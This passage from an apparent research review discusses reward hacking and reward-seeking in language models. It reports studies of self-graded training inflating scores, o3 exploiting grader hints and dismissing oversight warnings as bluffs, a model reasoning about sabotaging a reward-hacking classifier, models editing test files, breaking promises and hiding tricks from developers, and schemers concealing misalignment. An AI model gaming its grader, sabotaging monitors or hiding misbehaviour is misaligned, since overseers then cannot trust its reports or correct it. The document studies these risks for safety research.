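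A model could get a high reward on these tasks only by gaming them, which made gaming much easier to learn than it would be in ordinary training. Uuk and colleagues therefore rated the evidence from Denison and colleagues as needing caution on how well it measures reward hacking, how much of the phenomenon it covers, and whether it generalises outside the experiment. They call the overall case for reward hacking "weakly plausible", by which they mean the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the behaviour. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025.

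More recent work found reward hacking, in the broad sense, without such a curriculum. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models in versions of small grid worlds designed for safety research. Without training on these tasks, the models got high observed rewards while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that learned reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, followed up this result outside production training.

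### Making errors more convincing

Training a model to write its own grade is an extreme case. In most self-evaluation methods, the model answers, then judges its answer in a separate step, and training changes only how it answers. The model can still raise its reward by giving answers it will judge favourably. Several 2026 studies tested this arrangement more extensively than Africa and Ting tested theirs, though none repeated Africa and Ting's three conditions.

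In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers on 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the true solution instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient.

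The judge was the same model that was being trained, so it could have become more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the original version judge answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. The errors had become more convincing, and other models accepted more of them too. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on the full test set in one run.

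| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Zhou writes the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy as

$$(1 - c)\,f - c\,m \;\le\; 1 - c$$

where $c$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With $c = 0.2$, $f = 0.91$ and $m = 0.035$, the gap is about 0.72. The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou had made the model answer without working through the problem, to leave room for errors. When the model could reason first, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only about 0.09. This supports the simpler explanation of the differences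 between tasks in Africa and Ting's experiment: inflation is largest where the model makes the most mistakes.

With Gemma-3-12B as both the model and its judge, the acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

Selection can widen the gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one that its own judge preferred. The acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 0.20 for single programs and by 0.59 for the chosen ones, which passed the tests barely more often. The model wrote each program without aiming to win the selection, so we can't infer what a model is trying to do from a widening gap alone.

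### Improvement before collapse

A model can also learn a great deal from evaluating its own answers before the method fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same kind of mathematics problems. After each answer, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers.

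When training continued much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, so a short test of self-grading could have shown only the early improvement. The model's solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not stop accuracy from collapsing.

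Reasoning probably explains much of the difference from Zhou's result. Rentschler and Roberts let the model write out full solutions, which the judge could check. But the two studies also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Similar failures occur when trainers take the reward from other features of the model's output. One method samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one. If five of eight answers are 12 and the correct answer is 15, training strengthens the error. *Co-RL* (2026) shows this method collapsing after prolonged training. Another method rewards a model for confidence, measured by how far its next-word predictions are from treating all words as equally likely. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that this method, used alone, produced short, repetitive templates of about 100 tokens (words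 or parts of words) whatever the question. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent, and warns that such a model can learn to insert praise for its own predictions. Part of its reward therefore comes from fixed rules that praise cannot influence.

### Keeping the judgement independent

A small amount of outside information can stabilise self-evaluation. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

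Zhou found a remedy that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Telling the judge to recompute the solution barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one cut that to about 1%. An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so if it worked independently, its false acceptances would be limited to about 7%.

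In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and training rewarded only answers that matched the judge's. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the change prevented inflation. The model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, having a 1.7-billion-parameter judge commit to an answer first slightly widened the gap, and that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can compare exactly, such as numbers. This rules out one-sentence summaries, where Africa and Ting measured the most inflation.

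## Reward-seeking language models: whose reward, and for how long

Africa and Ting's models could have learned to write top grades without representing the grade as their reward, as a reward-seeker does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about that process.

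This definition does not specify what the model takes its reward to be. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, who supervised the study, has said the model might think about what the grader wants, what number a particular memory location holds, or what will update its weights (the parameters that training adjusts). Meinke counts any of these as reward-seeking, and in ordinary training they favour the same actions.

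A reward-seeking model might seek to satisfy the grader, get a high number in memory, or get the resulting training update. These goals lead to different behavior when the reward channel has a fault. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and a bug lets it overwrite the score that the training program will read. Exploiting the bug doesn't help satisfy the grader, but a model with either of the other two goals will do it. Once training has ended, there are no more updates to seek, but the model could still try to satisfy a grader or raise a stored number.

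In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) draws a similar distinction between wanting reinforcement and wanting to act in ways that training would have reinforced. He also gives a version of the argument Turner disputed, that training will push a capable model towards pursuing reinforcement whenever another goal lowers its score. Besides Turner's objection, he notes that such occasions may be too rare to matter. Kokotajlo and two colleagues put the chance that reinforcement would feature prominently in a fictional advanced AI's goals at 50%, 5% and 20%.

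### Reward, return and deployment

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several goals that training could produce for much the same reasons. A motivation is "fit" in this sense if acting on it gives it influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment, when people put the model to work. Training updates select for fitness, and so do developers when they choose which model to release. The post describes three main kinds of fitness-seeker:

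- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants strong reinforcement of its current action and doesn't care about the other actions in the episode.
- A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the one doing the work in deployment, even if it has to give up reward to get there.

A schemer also tries to get through training and into deployment, but only as a means to some long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that training might erode its reasoning about that goal if the model never needs it to score well, leaving a fitness-seeker.

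Basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action according to the return that follows it. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, so a model that seeks return on the action behaves identically to one that seeks reward on the episode.

Farquhar and colleagues' MONA method separates the two by scoring each action with an overseer's approval. Suppose a model writes tests and then code to pass them. Trivial tests would raise its final score from 0.6 to 1, but the overseer's approval is 0.9 for proper tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. If only the approval reinforces the choice of tests, a model that seeks the return on its action writes proper tests, while one that seeks the highest final score writes trivial ones.

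Redwood Research thinks a return-on-the-action seeker might be safer, because a single action is hardly enough to take over the world. Developers could drop the approval term in deployment, and the model would then choose all its actions to raise the final score. However, Redwood has limited trust in this protection. If one action gave the model control of the reward system, the model could easily reward the earlier actions that had helped. It might therefore coordinate its actions even if, when choosing each one, it cared only slightly about the reward for the others.

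Details of the training algorithm can favour influence-seeking instead. Many algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability. Suppose the update reaches its limit at a return of 1. A safe action with a return of 1 always gets the full update. A gamble with an even chance of 3 or 0 has a higher expected return, 1.5, but gets the full update only half the time. A model seeking influence on future behaviour would choose the safe action, so that motivation might spread faster than return-seeking.

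### Honest tests

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to detect some of these motivations. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it set its reward to the maximum. The model would understand that accepting the offer might stop the developers from deploying it.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept, since its goal doesn't extend past the episode. A return-on-the-action seeker should also accept if the action itself brings the maximum return. An influence-seeker and a schemer should both refuse, to protect their chance of deployment. The test therefore can't distinguish either of them from a model that refuses because it has good values. It also can't distinguish a return-on-the-action seeker from a reward-on-the-episode seeker, which would take a task that scores actions separately.

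The model also has to believe the offer. Suppose ordinary work during the test would earn a reward of 0.6. Accepting earns 1 if the offer is genuine, but 0 if the developers interrupt the model and train against what it did. A model that assigns probability $c$ to the offer being genuine expects a reward of $c$ from accepting, so it accepts only if $c$ is above 0.6. If developers train models to pass such tests, a reward-seeker may simply learn to distrust the offers.

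Redwood Research sees this as part of a wider problem. Developers who keep finding signs of misalignment can deploy the model anyway, train against the signs, or fall behind their competitors. Training against the signs may select for influence-seekers and schemers, which have a reason to hide their misalignment.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* shows how hard such tests are to interpret. The model is instructed to give an odd or an even number, while a hint indicates that a grader rewards the other kind. A checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. It also decoded hints written in a deliberately obscure programming language. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint, it still sometimes used it, and in some cases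 reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

One commenter thought this worked as an honest test and pointed to something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker, because an influence-seeker would not reveal itself so easily. Someone disagreed in a reply, arguing that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers wanted it to use the hint, so it wasn't knowingly sacrificing its future. They added that such misbehaviour seldom delays a release, so an influence-seeker might not need to avoid it.

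### My reward or everyone's

Many instances of a language model can run at once with the same weights. A goal such as "my reward in this episode" is indexical, meaning it refers to the instance that has it. A model might instead seek reward for all instances that share its weights, including later ones. That goal extends beyond the episode and makes the model much more like a schemer, since its instances would have a reason to cooperate and to hide misbehaviour from developers.

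Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, may favour the wider goal. People write about an AI model by a single name, as if all its instances were one individual. Developers may then train it to have a consistent character across conversations. When such a model first learns to pursue reward, its concept of itself might already include every instance.

Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect if instances' interests conflict. Suppose instances A and B have the same weights. A's task is to report whether a piece of code passed its tests by a trick, and B will attempt the same coding task tomorrow. If A reports honestly, it earns a reward of 1, but the developers will then repair the tests, and B will earn 0.5 on average. If A hides the trick, B can use it to earn 1, while A earns 0.7 on average because the developers sometimes notice.

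| A's choice | A's reward | B's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the trick | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hide the trick | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

An indexical reward-seeker reports the trick, while one that wants reward for both instances hides it. With ten later instances in B's position, the total reward would be 6 for reporting and 10.7 for hiding, so the incentive to hide the trick grows with the number of instances. If the model could start new instances, its choice would also depend on whether it counted total or average reward, much as in Kosoy's copying example.

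Training scores A's report separately, so it reinforces honest reporting more strongly. Over many episodes, this could turn the wider goal into an indexical one. The change might be small, since both goals aim at reward and differ only in whose reward they include. But a model that understood the process could report honestly during training to protect its wider goal, and act on that goal later. If episodes never affect each other, training does little to change the wider goal.

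Online training, which continues while a model is in use, could add to the pressure when several instances work on the same codebase. If each instance is rewarded only for its own part, time spent helping another instance lowers its score. Leaving hints for later instances also lowers its score, because this takes effort and a monitor may penalise it.

Meinke expects another kind of training to have the opposite effect. An agent may send parts of a long task to copies of itself, or have to continue from a summary when its record grows too long, which gives it a reason to identify with its other instances. He expects current training to include much more of this work than competition between agents. If one score covers the whole task, all the copies belong to one episode in Redwood Research's sense. Even an indexical reward-seeker should then help the other copies, so the training gives no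 direct evidence about whose reward the model wants. The model could still learn a broader idea of itself, which might carry over to cases where the instances have separate rewards.

Meinke also disputes the argument that the personas models learn in pretraining favour indexical goals. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default result of current training methods, not something developers have to work to instil. Meinke replies that pretraining could equally favour goals that refer to something in the real world rather than to the current episode.

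As mild evidence, Meinke cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They deliberately produced a reward-hacking model using environments from real production training. When they asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, it reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly. Nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode, so weakening it could not raise the model's reward in that episode. Meinke interprets this as the model valuing reward in general and wanting to make it easier for later instances to obtain.

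This would be a striking case of a model pursuing reward beyond the episode, since a habit of exploiting faulty tests doesn't by itself lead to sabotaging a classifier. But another possible explanation is that the model learned to act like a character that cheats and sabotages, without working out who would benefit. Højmark and colleagues note that "inoculation prompting" partly prevented the wider misbehaviour that the study found. This method asks for the hacks during training, so that they no longer go against instructions. The misbehaviour therefore depended partly on how the instructions presented the hacks, which fits a learned character at least as well as a general desire for reward.

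Redwood Research points out that a model rewarded after each small task has little time to seize power before its reward arrives, whereas one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has much longer. In another post, Redwood Research asks whether reward-seekers would respond to rewards that somebody might give them much later. Developers control the rewards in their own training but can't stop other people, or a future AI, from promising to reinforce an action retroactively. So even a model with a purely indexical goal might act against its developers for the sake of its own distant reward.

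### What models write about their graders

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about feedback and oversight had increased during part of o3's training, before any safety training. The researchers called such reasoning "metagaming" when the feedback or oversight lay outside the story in the prompt. For example, a model working on a coding task might speculate about hidden tests. In alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in general also increased in tests of engineering ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in at least one environment metagaming increased while reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

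Safety training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The OpenAI researchers could not yet tell whether the model in the first test had learned better motives or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

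These records show that the models could represent a grader, but a model can mention its grader without acting on that thought. Experiments that change a model's awareness give better evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing models' awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. This supports the view that the models take oversight into account rather than follow a fixed habit. It does not necessarily show that they want reward, since a model might behave well under observation for other reasons.

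Counting explicit statements can also miss much of a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found statements about being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The drop might reflect less awareness or just less writing about it.

Anthropic has therefore looked for signs of grader awareness in models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 showed such signs even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a remark in the model's reasoning because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward. It doesn't show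 whether the model wanted reward or used its knowledge of the grader to work out what the task required.

### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues tested directly whether a model's beliefs about a grader affect its behaviour. They trained models on invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences, because a model might recognise a statement of those preferences in the prompt as a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no such behaviour to copy.

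As in the earlier example of list comprehensions, a model might still adopt the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred behaviour $f$ while another authority, such as the users or the developer's leadership, preferred the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of $f$ in the two copies, the measure of how far the model sides with the grader is

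$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and a model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. They attributed this to weak training, since that model had started out favouring the grader.

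They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training, using harmless choices such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

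In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader wanted the task done about doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. A similar difference appeared in the test with falsified records.

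Reward-hacking training increased the effect too. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These results are the strongest evidence here that training can teach a model to pursue what it believes a grader wants, because a habit of editing test files would not make a model switch from loops to list comprehensions based on what it had read about graders.

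The results come mostly from short tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Because the documents describe a grader's preferences, the results don't show whether a model would take control of a number in memory or try to control its own updates.

Learned habits may still explain much of what people see in ordinary use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". It reports that Claude Opus readily accepts that a user dislikes work made to look more successful than it is, but keeps producing it, whereas a model trying to please that user would stop. But a model still aiming at the kind of grader it met in training could also persist, because the user's complaint is not evidence about that grader. In the comments,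 Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the Højmark study, pointed to its results. The essay's author already accepted that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and saw the two kinds of behaviour as separate phenomena that appear in different contexts.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents in that year's Hugging Face incident on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked. This suggests that the agents had a model of the scorer, but it doesn't establish whose score they cared about.

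The experiments with contrasting beliefs don't settle that question either. In a discussion of agents that help their peers, Schoen noted that the models in the study almost certainly had no multi-agent training, whereas newer models presumably did. To find out whose reward a model seeks, researchers would need to give it a choice like A's, in which the action that earns the current instance more reward leaves later instances with less.
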